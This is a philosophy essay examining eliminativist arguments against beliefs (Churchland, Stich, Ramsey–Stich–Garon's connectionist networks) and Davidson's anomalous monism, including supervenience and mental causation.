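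The remaining combination is irreducibility with loss of use. Roden argues that if psychology is irreducible, it would be useless to "hyperplastic" agents, which could change any part of themselves as finely as they liked without ceasing to be agents or losing that ability. Quine's example shows that irreducibility alone wouldn't make psychology useless. Roden accepts that rough generalisations connecting mind and body may be reliable for creatures like us, whose basic design stays much the same, so his argument also depends on how drastically the imagined agents could change.

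Even if he is right about these agents, they might still have beliefs. For a representationalist, that depends on whether they have the right inner states, whatever they call those states. The question is harder for an interpretivist, for whom it depends on how the agents could be interpreted. But on Byrne's version of interpretivism, they would lack beliefs only if an ideal interpreter could find none, and that doesn't depend on whether the agents themselves find talk of beliefs worth using.

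## Arguments that beliefs and desires do not exist

The best-known argument that ordinary people have no beliefs comes from Churchland (1981). In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, he argued that belief-and-desire psychology is so badly mistaken that a completed neuroscience will displace it, much as modern chemistry displaced alchemy. If that happens, we will have to conclude that nobody has ever believed anything.

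The argument has five premises:

1. Belief-and-desire psychology is an empirical theory, so it can be false.
2. It leaves many important mental phenomena unexplained, including sleep, learning and mental illness.
3. It has hardly improved in about 2,500 years.
4. Other common-sense theories, such as folk physics, turned out to be false.
5. It doesn't fit with the rest of science and probably won't fit a completed neuroscience.

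Churchland concluded that beliefs are a serious candidate for elimination, and accepted that the evidence didn't yet support a stronger claim. Lycan says that nobody accepts eliminativism without qualification, and that even its best-known supporters treat it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

The first premise is theory-theory, which Churchland supported by comparing psychology with physics. A body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, whatever numbers m and f are. Likewise, someone who hopes that p and discovers that p is pleased that p, whatever proposition p is. Psychological laws use relations between propositions, such as one following from another, just as physical laws use relations between numbers, such as division. Some philosophers reply that belief-and-desire psychology sets out an ideal of rational thinking, which no discovery about the brain could refute.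 Churchland answered that the law relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume depends on arithmetic, yet nobody thinks it sets an ideal for gases. His answer shows that generalisations about beliefs can be descriptions, and so can be false, though it doesn't explain why we criticise people for groundless beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminative materialism also attributes the fourth premise to Churchland's article, as an inference that this folk theory is probably false because folk theories have a poor record. But in the article, Churchland lists discarded views mainly to show that common sense can contain theories. People used to think that the sphere of the heavens turns daily, that a moving object soon comes to rest if no force acts on it, and that weight is an intrinsic feature of a body. The list only weakly supports elimination. There is no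 sphere of the heavens, but physicists who corrected the old views of motion and weight didn't conclude that nothing moves or has weight. At most, this record suggests that we are wrong about what beliefs are like.

### Gaps and stagnation

Churchland lists many phenomena that belief-and-desire psychology barely explains, including sleep, mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the speed with which people retrieve a relevant memory, and the ability to hit a moving car with a snowball. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* (Horgan and Woodward 1985) replies that a theory can fail to explain everything without being radically false. This seems right. Nobody rejects the theory of the tides because it doesn't explain earthquakes, and Churchland himself said that the gaps don't yet show that belief-and-desire psychology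 is false.

Learning is harder to set aside, because beliefs are supposed to be among the things we learn. If learning consists of storing and rearranging beliefs, an infant would need to be able to do that before learning anything. But Churchland argues that people must learn how to form and handle a large stock of beliefs, so some learning must work in another way. Fodor would deny this, since he holds that infants think in a language-like code from birth. Even if Churchland is right, this shows only that much of what the brain does involves no beliefs, and an adult who learned to have beliefs still has them.

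Churchland argues that belief-and-desire psychology has stagnated. People once applied it far more widely, and thought that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous. Over the last two or three thousand years they have restricted it to human beings and the higher animals. Even within that smaller area, he says, we are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was. The restriction carries little weight as evidence against the psychology, since giving up the idea that the wind is angry is no reason to doubt that people get angry.

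Horgan and Woodward rejected the second part as unfair, because belief-and-desire psychology has inspired productive research in scientific psychology. One example is attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour, which Egan (1995) discusses for another purpose in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Researchers in this field have argued that a person's self-esteem and risk of depression depend partly on whether she thinks her failures come from something in herself or from bad luck. Nothing like this attempt to explain a mental illness by what people believe existed in Sophocles' time.

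Rosenberg (2022) restates the charge more carefully in *How to be an Eliminativist*. He grants that belief-and-desire psychology predicts what a few people near us will do over short periods better than any other method does. But its predictions get worse for larger groups, more distant people and longer periods, and he thinks that neither their range nor their precision has improved since people first made them. In his view, even behavioural economists, who test formal versions of the theory in laboratories, haven't made it more precise.

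Lack of change counts against a theory only if the theory needs to change, as Churchland recognised when he said that perfect theories perhaps need not evolve. The third premise therefore depends on how serious the gaps are, and adds less to the second than it seems to.

### Predictive success

Jerry Fodor and other defenders of belief point out that we predict each other's actions very well, and they think the best explanation is that belief-and-desire psychology is roughly true. Churchland called this success remarkable but didn't think it proved much. People tend to ignore the failures of a familiar theory, and they credited the phlogiston theory of burning with many successes before they had a better one. Alchemists could control some chemical changes, but Churchland thought they owed this more to craft knowledge passed from master to apprentice than to their theory.

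I doubt that craft knowledge could explain our success in the same way. When Mrs Gardner asked for a bottle of wine, an observer could predict that somebody would arrive with one. If she had asked for a stuffed owl, the observer could have predicted that somebody would bring a stuffed owl, even if nobody had ever asked for one before. Remembered cases wouldn't cover entirely new requests, so the content we attribute to people must correspond to something about them. This is good evidence that human behaviour has the pattern Dennett describes, but much weaker evidence about what produces the pattern.

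Some defenders say that this is all we need, because calling something a belief describes only what it does, not what it is made of. Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, agree that any theory can be radically mistaken, and that folk psychology is radically mistaken about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires. But they think we have unusually strong evidence that the theory is true of us, because it is only about functions.

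Churchland had attacked this kind of defence with an imaginary alchemist. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. Suppose that, when modern chemistry arrived, one of them had said that "ensouled by mercury" only meant being disposed to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with certain other things. He could then have claimed that alchemy was true at a more abstract level than chemistry. Churchland argued that we would rightly have ignored him, and that describing beliefs by their function isn't enough to save them either. However, the alchemist's new definition keeps the word but gives up most of what the spirit was meant to explain. Belief-and-desire psychology still yields new predictions when we define beliefs by what they do, so the comparison is less damaging than Churchland thought.

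Many people would object that they know by introspection that they have beliefs. Churchland replied that we describe what we find through introspection in the terms of a theory we already hold. People who watched the night sky were once just as sure that they could see a sphere of stars turning. Introspection therefore can't settle the question by itself, though an eliminativist still has to explain why it misleads us so consistently.

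### What neuroscientists might put in its place

Churchland thought belief-and-desire psychology did worst on the fifth premise. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of what human beings are and how they move, and beliefs play no part in it. He imagined a future theory that describes a person's mental state as a set of "solids" moving in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence the person accepts would be a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, carrying some information about what was happening in the person's brain but omitting most of it, and no state in the theory would correspond to a belief.

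Churchland also imagined a radio link that connects two people's brains as closely as the two halves of one brain are connected. About 200 million fibres join the halves. Even at one bit a second each, they would carry 200 million bits a second, whereas spoken English carries fewer than 500. People with such a link might give up language, and with it talk of beliefs. That would be instrumental elimination, and it wouldn't show that their grandparents had no beliefs. The theory of solids comes closer to showing this, but Churchland made it up as an illustration and had no evidence for it.

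Rosenberg thinks that neuroscientists have begun to provide the evidence. Certain cells near a rat's hippocampus fire depending on the rat's direction and speed and on the size and shape of its surroundings. "Place cells" in the hippocampus combine these signals, and an experimenter can tell where the rat is from which place cells are firing. Other firing patterns, which return to the hippocampus from the front of the brain, let the experimenter predict which path the rat will take. According to Rosenberg, only the order and strength of the firing have any effect, so none of these states is about anything. He expects the same to be true of people, because their brains have similar cells and circuits.

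Rosenberg also says that these processes do exactly what beliefs would do for the rat. If Lewis is right that a belief is whatever does a belief's job, then these processes seem to be the rat's beliefs. Rosenberg must answer that a belief's job includes being about something, and that firing cells aren't about anything. A follower of Dretske would disagree, since place cells indicate where the rat is and its brain uses them to steer. Rosenberg thinks that theories like Dretske's came close to explaining content but didn't succeed. His conclusion therefore depends on a disputed philosophical claim as well as on the recordings.

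In 1986, Patricia Churchland objected more specifically to Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are inner sentences. The brain contains spikes of voltage and spreading activity, and it is hard to see anything like a sentence there. Zenon Pylyshyn answered that it is equally hard to find a computer's symbols by looking at its wiring, because the wiring is the wrong level to look at. Dennett thought the complaint had the wrong target, and found it curious that anyone should try to refute folk psychology by showing that Fodor is mistaken. An ordinary person who says that Anna expects rain has no opinion about whether there are sentences in Anna's head.

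### Sorting states by content

In 1983 Stephen Stich argued against belief from within computational psychology. We ordinarily classify beliefs by their content, and the encyclopedia entry gives three reasons why Stich thought scientists shouldn't.

One argument is that sorting mental states by their content can hide differences that affect what people do. Suppose Ben doesn't realise that his dentist is the woman who lives at number 12. If he learns that his dentist is away, he cancels his appointment, but if he learns that the woman at number 12 is away, he offers to water her plants. Both beliefs are about the same woman and the same absence, yet they have different effects. Sorting by content is also vague, and it fails for young children and people with some mental illnesses. A three-year-old may say that her mother is a lawyer without knowing what lawyers do, and it isn't clear whether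 she believes it. Stich proposed that psychologists should instead sort states by their syntax, meaning the form or physical properties that determine how they interact. A computer likewise processes symbols according to their form, regardless of what they mean.

Stich noted that this doesn't show that there are no beliefs. His argument supports only scientific elimination, and even that conclusion is less drastic than it sounds, because if psychologists found syntactic states that did most of what we expect of beliefs, we could reasonably say that they had discovered what beliefs are.

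### Losing one belief at a time

To get from science to existence, an eliminativist has to describe a mind in which nothing comes close to being a belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, tried to do this with a working model. They first needed to say what a belief would have to be like, and they named their answer "propositional modularity". It combines three claims about beliefs and other propositional attitudes:

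- They are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one on its own, and one can be active while another is idle.
- They are semantically interpretable, which means that each has a content.
- They help to cause other attitudes and, in the end, behaviour.

We can make sense of Henry waking from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator, which suggests that we think of beliefs as separate items. Egan doubts that anyone can lose just one belief. In her version of the example, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, so he also no longer believes that callers can't reach him. Her objection requires only a small correction to the argument.

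We also think that a person can draw a conclusion from one belief and not from another that would also have supported it. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel has closed for the season and the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume there is a fact about which it was, even if Clouseau can't remember.

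Many older models of memory fit this picture. In a "semantic network", for example, each remembered proposition has its own node, with links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one proposition's node without changing the rest, and can check whether the model used a particular node when it answered a question.

### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues built a different kind of model, called Network A, with 16 input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. A unit's activity depends on the activity of each unit that feeds into it, multiplied by a number called the connection's weight, plus a number of its own called a bias. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, and everything it has learned is stored in those 73 numbers.

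The network's task was to judge whether simple sentences about dogs, cats and fish were true. Sixteen ones and zeros represented each sentence, eight for the animal and eight for what the sentence says about it. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true sentences, such as "Cats have paws" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas" and "Dogs have fins". Back-propagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

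The trained network could also classify sentences that weren't in its training set. It classified "Cats have legs" as true, though its training had included only "Dogs have legs" and the false "Fish have legs", and it classified "Cats have scales" as false.

No part of Network A stores only the information that dogs have fur. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so the first two input units are on for every sentence, and their weights affect all sixteen judgements. Two other input units are on only for dogs, but their weights affect the judgements of all six sentences about dogs. The network also uses the same four hidden units for every judgement. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition, rather than another, helped to cause a particular answer.

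They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one more node, but these two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences was the new belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others with slightly different training, but these networks share no feature, described in connectionist terms, that a scientist could use in a law. The commonsense view that everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a psychologically important way would therefore be mistaken if people's memories worked like these networks.

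The argument applies only to networks that spread information across their weights and whose single units don't stand for recognisable things. The network must also be a model of thinking itself. If it only shows how neurons carry out the operations of an older kind of model, the older model may still be right and may include beliefs.

### Looking for the missing beliefs

One objection is that a network trained on sixteen sentences is a toy. Dennett doubted that anyone could train such a network on a few thousand propositions, and other critics pointed out that Henry needs to hear only once where the keys are, whereas Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that their networks were toys, but they claimed only that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs. This conditional can be true even if human memory works differently.

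Other critics tried to find beliefs in the networks, suggesting that each pattern of values in the hidden units might be a belief. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other sentences produce other patterns. But a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, and a network can have only one pattern at a time, whereas Anna has thousands of beliefs even while she is asleep.

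A better suggestion is that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so one can't be active while another is idle, whereas Clouseau's belief about the hotel can be active while his belief about the train is idle. This is a good answer to someone who accepts propositional modularity, but a dispositionalist may not accept that beliefs have to be separate causes.

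Network A is also a poor test of the Clouseau case, because it gives a verdict on one sentence at a time and never draws inferences from one stored sentence to another. The closest it comes to drawing a conclusion is when it accepts "Cats have legs". An experimenter could retrain it without "Dogs have legs" to see whether it still accepted the sentence about cats. This would show whether the sentence about dogs affected the training, but not whether a separate state was at work when the network gave its answer. A similar test wouldn't settle which belief Clouseau used. If he knew about both the hotel and the train, either belief alone might have led him to the same conclusion, and common sense still allows that he used only the one about the hotel.

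Egan accepts that beliefs are separate causes but denies that they must correspond to separate parts of the network. Biologists say that a gene causes sickle-cell disease. Egan thinks the complex structure underlying the gene is unlikely to be a significant unit in biochemistry, but that would be no reason to doubt that the gene causes the disease. Similarly, a belief might be a separate cause in psychology even if the weights underlying it look like an arbitrary collection to someone studying the network.

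Egan also argues that the everyday idea of belief includes nothing about how beliefs are stored. Children understand beliefs, desires and intentions by the age of six or seven, but show no sign of having views about the architecture of the mind. Adults disagree about what beliefs are made of, or have no idea, yet largely agree about who believes what. On this "minimalist" view, folk psychology could still be false, for example if Martians moved most people's limbs and mouths by remote control, so that those people's own beliefs and desires didn't cause what they did. But a discovery about how memory is organised wouldn't be enough to refute folk psychology.

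I find this persuasive about how beliefs are stored, but less so about how they cause actions. People may have no opinion about where Clouseau's two beliefs are, but they assume that one could have caused him to act while the other played no part. If nothing in his brain, however scattered or complicated, differed between those two cases, it is hard to see what would make the assumption true. The comparison with the gene doesn't help here, because people with the sickle-cell gene share some structure that others lack.

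Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel addressed this problem in 1994. According to Egan, they described a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, although no single part of the network contains it. The encyclopedia entry adds that critics of this kind think we can pick out which stored information was causally relevant to a given result if our analysis is sophisticated enough. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that a hidden system of separate coding would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely. Forster and Saidel's example proves that information can be spread out and still be separable, but not that this is true of Network A or the human brain.

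Martin Davies argued in 1991 that concepts raise a similar problem. Someone who knows what a bachelor is can infer that Oscar is unmarried if he is a bachelor, and likewise for Elmer. Davies thought common sense requires the same inner state to be involved in both inferences. But in some distributed networks, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar only resemble each other, and they share no part that stands for coffee. Egan replies that common sense requires only that the person has mastered the concept, and leaves it to scientists to find out what that involves. Her reply is stronger here than in Clouseau's case, because hardly anyone has an everyday opinion about whether the same inner state is involved whenever they think about coffee.

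### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

Many philosophers have thought they could dismiss eliminativism without looking at brains or networks. One common argument is that people who sincerely assert something believe it, so an eliminativist who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one belief, and eliminativism is false.

The sentence "there are no beliefs" doesn't contradict itself, since it was true before there was life. The objection to eliminativism has to be that nobody could assert the sentence truly. This relies on the principle that assertion requires belief, which is part of the theory that eliminativists reject. Paul Churchland illustrated the mistake with an example he credited to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that living things differed from dead ones by having "vital spirit". Someone could have argued that a person who denies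 vital spirit must be dead if he is right, and that a dead man's noises mean nothing. This argument fails because it assumes that only vital spirit can make a person alive. The objection to eliminativism likewise assumes that only beliefs can make an assertion meaningful.

This reply works against that version, but Paul Boghossian gave one that is harder to answer. He argued that the best reasons for denying that thoughts have content apply equally to sentences, because they are reasons to doubt that anything could have content. Having content, in the relevant sense, means being true under some conditions and false under others. If no sentence has content, no sentence is true or false, including the sentences eliminativists write. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that eliminativists can reject this account of language and look for another. They thought the difficulty of finding one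 makes eliminativism implausible, but not incoherent.

Rosenberg takes up the challenge by pointing to Brian Skyrms's mathematical models, in which very simple organisms without thoughts come to coordinate by signals through natural selection or trial and error. On this view, words are tools that spread because they help people work together, and "true" is one of those tools. But Rosenberg also says that many useful words, such as words for colours, are seriously defective as descriptions of reality. It is hard to see how a description could be defective in this way unless there were something it could get right or wrong. He could say that good descriptions are those that lead to better predictions, but he would then have to explain what it is for a prediction to come true. The charge of self-refutation shows that anyone who denies all content needs a new account of language as well as of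 the mind, though it doesn't prove that there are beliefs.

The argument from the two networks avoids most of this trouble. Ramsey and colleagues say that Network A as a whole encodes a set of propositions, and deny only that it contains separate states with contents of their own. Someone who drew the eliminativist conclusion from their work would have to give up the idea that assertions express individual beliefs, but could still say that some assertions are true.

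### An "if" about inner structure

Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether there are beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether connectionist models of memory would succeed. They also pointed out that someone confident that memory works like Network A can use their argument to conclude that there are no beliefs, while someone certain that there are beliefs, like Fodor, can use it to conclude that memory doesn't work like Network A.

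After Forster and Saidel's reply, the argument needs a stricter condition than it did in 1990. What a person knows must be spread over many connections, and it must also be impossible for any analysis to separate one piece of that knowledge from the rest, so that no piece can come, go or take effect on its own. Even then, the conclusion follows only for those who think that beliefs must be separate causes, as Fodor does and as most people apparently do when they wonder what gave the butler away. It doesn't follow for Dennett, who doesn't think they must be, because the pattern in people's behaviour would still be there.

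Whether the condition holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between brains and artificial networks, including the language models in which researchers now look for individual stored facts. Suppose a neuroscientist could remove Henry's knowledge of where the keys are while leaving the rest of what he knows about cars, keys and refrigerators almost untouched. That would be good evidence that his memory is not like Network A.

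## Why psychology might be irreducible to physics

Donald Davidson argued that even if a neuroscientist found the change in Henry's brain that was his forgetting where the keys are, nobody could list the brain state that goes with every belief and so derive psychology from physics. He still held that every case of forgetting or coming to believe something is a physical event, and he called his view anomalous monism. "Monism" means that all events are of one kind, the physical kind, and "anomalous" means that mental events, described as mental, don't fall under strict laws.

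The neuroscientist's list would consist of bridge laws. Under a bridge law, as formulated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, something is in a certain mental state if and only if it is in a certain physical state. If there can't be any such laws, psychology is theoretically irreducible, at least on the traditional account of reduction.

### Three claims that seem to conflict

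Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), starts from three claims:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
3. There are no strict laws with which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Davidson has in mind mental events such as noticing, deciding and coming to believe. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, his decisions and calculations must have moved his body, and those movements must have led to the sinking. If a man sees a ship approaching, the ship has caused him to believe that it is approaching.

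Suppose Anna's decision to pick up her umbrella causes her arm to move. A strict law must then cover both events, but given the third claim, it cannot be a law about decisions and arm movements.

Davidson reconciles these claims by distinguishing events from their descriptions. An event happens once, at a particular time, but can have many descriptions. For example, "the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79" and "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii" describe the same event. One event causes another however we describe them, but a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day destroyed the bridge, but no law connects newsworthiness with collapsing bridges. The second claim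 requires only that cause and effect have some descriptions under which a strict law covers them.

Davidson then argues that Anna's decision must be a physical event. Some strict law covers the decision and the movement of her arm, but it can't describe the decision as a decision. He thinks such a law could be stated only in the language of physics, because he expects only physics to form a complete system that nothing outside it can disturb. The decision must therefore have a description in that language, and for Davidson any event with such a description is physical.

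This conclusion, that each particular mental event is some particular physical event, is called token identity. Type identity is the stronger claim that each kind of mental event is a kind of physical event. If only token identity is true, Anna's decision on Monday and the same decision on Tuesday could be physically very different. Earlier philosophers had assumed that evidence for any identity between mind and brain had to come from laws linking the two. Davidson instead used the absence of such laws as a premise, and his argument required no brain research.

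### Blood in the kitchen

Roden illustrates the view with Helen, who sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. This explanation describes both events in mental terms and makes sense of her new belief in light of what she saw. Like any explanation of this kind, it relies on her other beliefs, perhaps that Justin was at home and had received threats.

We could also say that light bounced off a red liquid and reached Helen's eyes, and signals then spread through her brain until a certain pattern of activity appeared. This is closer to physics but still too loose for a strict law, since a stroke could have stopped the signals halfway. In his later writings Davidson said that a strict law would read something like this: whenever forces and matter have one distribution across a region of a certain size, they will have another distribution at a later time.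 The region would have to be much larger than Helen to include everything that could interfere.

A physicist who knew this law, and where all the matter was, could work out where it would be a moment later. Part of that arrangement would be Helen's new belief that someone had murdered Justin. But the physicist couldn't deduce that Helen had this belief from the law alone, because the law has no terms for murder or belief. She would also need a bridge law.

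These later remarks also weaken token identity. In 1970 Davidson thought physical terms alone could single out each mental event. But if the law's descriptions cover a whole region, they don't single out Helen's belief. He eventually claimed only that some physical description applies to each mental event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this may be too weak to count as materialism, since "it occurred in the Milky Way" is a physical description of a sort.

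### Strict laws and hedged ones

A strict law, in Davidson's sense, must belong to a theory that is closed, so that nothing outside its subject matter affects what happens inside it, and comprehensive, so that its laws cover everything that happens there. Yoo, in *Anomalous Monism*, points out that "All men are mortal" has no exceptions but isn't strict in this sense. A strict law can be probabilistic, as long as no further information would improve its predictions.

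Psychology isn't a closed system, because physical events such as a blow to the head can interrupt any train of thought. This rules out strict laws that mention only mental events. An exact law about beliefs would have to mention physical conditions too, so Davidson's main task is to show that there can't be strict laws relating the mental to the physical.

He has no objection to hedged generalisations, which hold only for the most part or "other things being equal". An example is that people who believe they are pregnant tend to stop smoking. Davidson allows such generalisations to do three things:

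- They give us good reason to expect that what has usually happened will usually happen again.
- They support claims about particular causes, such as the claim that seeing the blood caused Helen's belief.
- They give us reason to think that some strict law covers the particular case, even though we can't state it.

Davidson denies that we could turn psychological generalisations into strict laws by adding more psychological conditions. Physicists can often sharpen a rough generalisation by adding further physical conditions. But if we add to the generalisation about smoking that the woman cares about her baby's health, we must also add that she knows smoking is harmful, that she isn't too upset to think about it, and so on, and Davidson thinks we would never finish the list.

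Anomalous monism is therefore compatible with much of psychology and neuroscience. A scientist could find that damage to one part of the brain usually makes people forget recent events, and rely on that finding with new patients.

### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson's case against strict mixed laws starts from how we find out what people think. He asks how someone could work out an agent's beliefs, desires and meanings from evidence that doesn't presuppose them, a task he calls radical interpretation. Byrne compares the radical interpreter to a scientifically minded visitor to an utterly strange land. Her evidence might be that a man says "Es regnet" when it is raining.

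The visitor can't tell what the man means without some idea of what he believes. "Es regnet" might mean that it is raining, if he has noticed the rain, or that it is snowing, if he has mistaken the rain for snow. But she can't tell what he believes without understanding what he says, so she has to work out both together. To do this she relies on what Davidson calls the principle of charity. She looks for an interpretation that makes the man, by her own standards, "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

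The interpreter has no choice about being charitable. Suppose she interpreted the man as believing that rain is dry, that it rises from the ground and that people burn it for heat. It would be hard to see why any of these beliefs was about rain. A person can have false beliefs about something only if he has enough true beliefs to be thinking about it at all. Some philosophers prefer a principle of humanity, under which the interpreter should make the speaker intelligible rather than right. If someone sprays a hose past the window and the man says "Es regnet", she can attribute to him the false belief that it is raining, because she would have made the same mistake.

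Davidson officially lets the interpreter know which sentences the man holds true. Byrne objects that holding a sentence true is already an attitude, and thinks the interpreter should start with only sounds and bodily movements. That would make her task harder, but she would still need charity.

### Why every attribution stays open

Helen rings the police and tells them that someone has murdered Justin. That evening she cooks his supper and leaves a message asking when he will be home. We might conclude that she never really believed he was dead, or that she did but couldn't take it in, or that she left the message to mislead the police. Next week we may learn something that changes our minds again. Each time, we revise our view of what Helen believed that evening to fit with everything else she thinks and does, without learning anything new about her brain at that moment.

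A strict bridge law would determine what a person believes from her physical state, whether or not that belief made sense given her other beliefs and desires. Davidson thinks that if we attributed beliefs this way, we would no longer be talking about beliefs, because part of what makes something a belief is that it is answerable to the person's other reasons.

He accepts that physical measurements depend on each other too. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If sticks regularly broke this rule, we couldn't make sense of length, just as we can't make sense of a person's beliefs without finding a good deal of rationality in them. But physics has no principle that requires a stick's behavior to be reasonable. An astronomer may revise her estimate of a planet's position to fit her other observations, but never to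 make the planet's behavior more reasonable.

Davidson accepts that mental and physical descriptions could match. If people have only finitely many thoughts about rain, a long enough list of physical conditions would fit all of them. But he thinks we would have no reason to expect a list that fit past thoughts to fit the next one exactly. He compares this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is grue, but nobody concludes that the emeralds still in the ground are grue, because that would mean they are blue. Davidson thinks mental and physical words are similarly unsuited to each other in strict laws, though he adds that past links between mind and body, unlike grue emeralds, do justify rough predictions.

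### How good the argument is

Davidson said he could offer nothing for this conclusion that deserved to be called a proof. The most doubtful step is the inference from how we attribute beliefs to what they are. Doctors also revise a diagnosis when new symptoms appear, yet the patient had one particular disease all along. A representationalist can likewise say that Helen's brain settled what she believed in the kitchen, and that we are slowly finding out what it was. Davidson's argument is stronger if interpretivism is true, since there is then no fact about what Helen believes beyond what the best interpretation would attribute to her. Even then, a critic could ask why an interpretation based on all the possible evidence wouldn't match her physical state exactly. Davidson replies that we never have all the evidence, but this limit on us doesn't obviously prevent a law from existing.

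Davidson also accepted the indeterminacy of interpretation, an idea he took from Quine, but he accepted that his conclusion didn't depend on it. Indeterminacy means that several different interpretations can fit all the possible evidence about a person, and no further fact makes just one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* points out that even if the physical facts leave open what Helen believes, a law could still list the acceptable interpretations or state what they have in common. Davidson himself thought that in the least controversial cases the interpretations differ only in notation, as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit do.

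Other philosophers have tried to strengthen the argument. In Jaegwon Kim's version, bridge laws would let us attribute beliefs by purely physical rules that ignore rationality, so we might have to attribute a jumble of beliefs that no rational creature could have. Yoo reports the reply that the physical rules might happen to preserve the rational connections. This seems possible, since the circuits in a pocket calculator obey physical laws that have nothing to do with arithmetic, and its answers are still correct.

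William Child argued instead that nobody could write down all the principles of rationality. Suppose Helen believes that if Justin is alive he will ring by noon, and he doesn't ring. She could conclude that he is dead or that she was wrong about the call, and logic doesn't determine which. But a psychophysical law would predict what Helen will think, not what she ought to think, so it could be exact even if nobody could write down all the principles of rationality.

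### Dependence without usable laws

Davidson said that the mental supervenes on the physical, which means that two events can't differ mentally unless they also differ physically. On his view, even if no strict laws connect beliefs with brains, Helen's beliefs can't change while everything physical stays the same. Yoo compares this to a picture made of ink dots, which nobody can change without moving, adding or removing a dot.

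We can infer very little from supervenience about which physical differences matter. Suppose a surgeon alters one connection in Helen's brain. Supervenience implies that if Helen's beliefs have changed, something physical has changed too. But the surgeon already knows that something physical has changed, and she can't infer from supervenience whether any belief has. Supervenience also implies that if Helen's entire physical situation recurred, her beliefs would recur too. Nobody will ever use that prediction, because the situation would have to match down to the last particle.

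The situation may have to include more than her brain. Davidson thought that what people mean by "water" depends on which substance they learned the word from, so two people with identical brains could have different thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Related Issues*, he also held that a physical duplicate of a person who appeared from nowhere would have no thoughts, because it would have no history of learning. A bridge law could include surroundings and history, but each added condition would make it harder to use.

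Davidson used a result of Alfred Tarski's to show that one thing can depend on another without any rule connecting them. In a formal language that can express enough mathematics, nobody can define the true sentences by the arrangement of their symbols using only the language's own resources. Yet two sentences with the same symbols in the same order can't differ in truth. Davidson warned against pressing the comparison because, unlike Tarski, he had no proof.

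Some critics think supervenience reintroduces strict laws. If physical duplicates must be mental duplicates, then a complete physical description of Helen's situation guarantees her belief, and that looks like a strict law with a very long "if" clause. Child answers that such a detailed description may fit only one event in the history of the world, whereas a law must be general enough for us to confirm it with further cases. Davidson later suggested that the links between mental and physical properties are themselves hedged.

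In *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, McLaughlin (2015) examines a dilemma that philosophers often attribute to Kim. Weak supervenience compares duplicates only within one possible world, so it allows an exact physical copy of Helen, in another world physically just like ours, to think about something else. This seems too weak to make her thoughts depend on her body. Strong supervenience rules this case out by comparing duplicates across possible worlds, but it then seems incompatible with anomalous monism. McLaughlin thinks this is a false dilemma, but he finds a related one that he considers serious and unresolved. Even if strong supervenience is true and there are strict laws linking physical and mental states, a surgeon could not use them to predict how her next cut will affect Helen's beliefs.

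### Whether beliefs make a difference

Many critics think that on Davidson's view, mental events cause things, but never because they are mental. Suppose an explosion in Smith's cellar starts a fire, and the explosion is also the loudest sound ever heard there. The loudest sound then caused the fire, but its loudness played no part. The critics say the same of Helen's belief. It caused her to ring the police, but only because it was a physical event of a certain sort, and its being about a murder made no difference.

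Davidson replied that events, not properties, cause things. He thought that when we say the explosion caused the fire because it was hot, not because it was loud, we are explaining the fire rather than just naming its cause. McLaughlin answered that we can ask why one event caused another without treating properties as causes. This seems fair, and Davidson still has to explain why the content of Helen's belief is more relevant to her action than the loudness is to the fire.

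Davidson's more promising answer uses hedged generalisations, so it doesn't need strict laws. A silent explosion would still have started the fire, so the noise made no difference, but Helen wouldn't have rung the police if she hadn't believed that someone had murdered Justin. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer defended mental causes along these lines in 1987. Davidson added that physics doesn't answer the question we usually ask about an action like Helen's. A physicist could explain why her finger moved as it did, but someone who asks why she rang the police wants to know her reasons.

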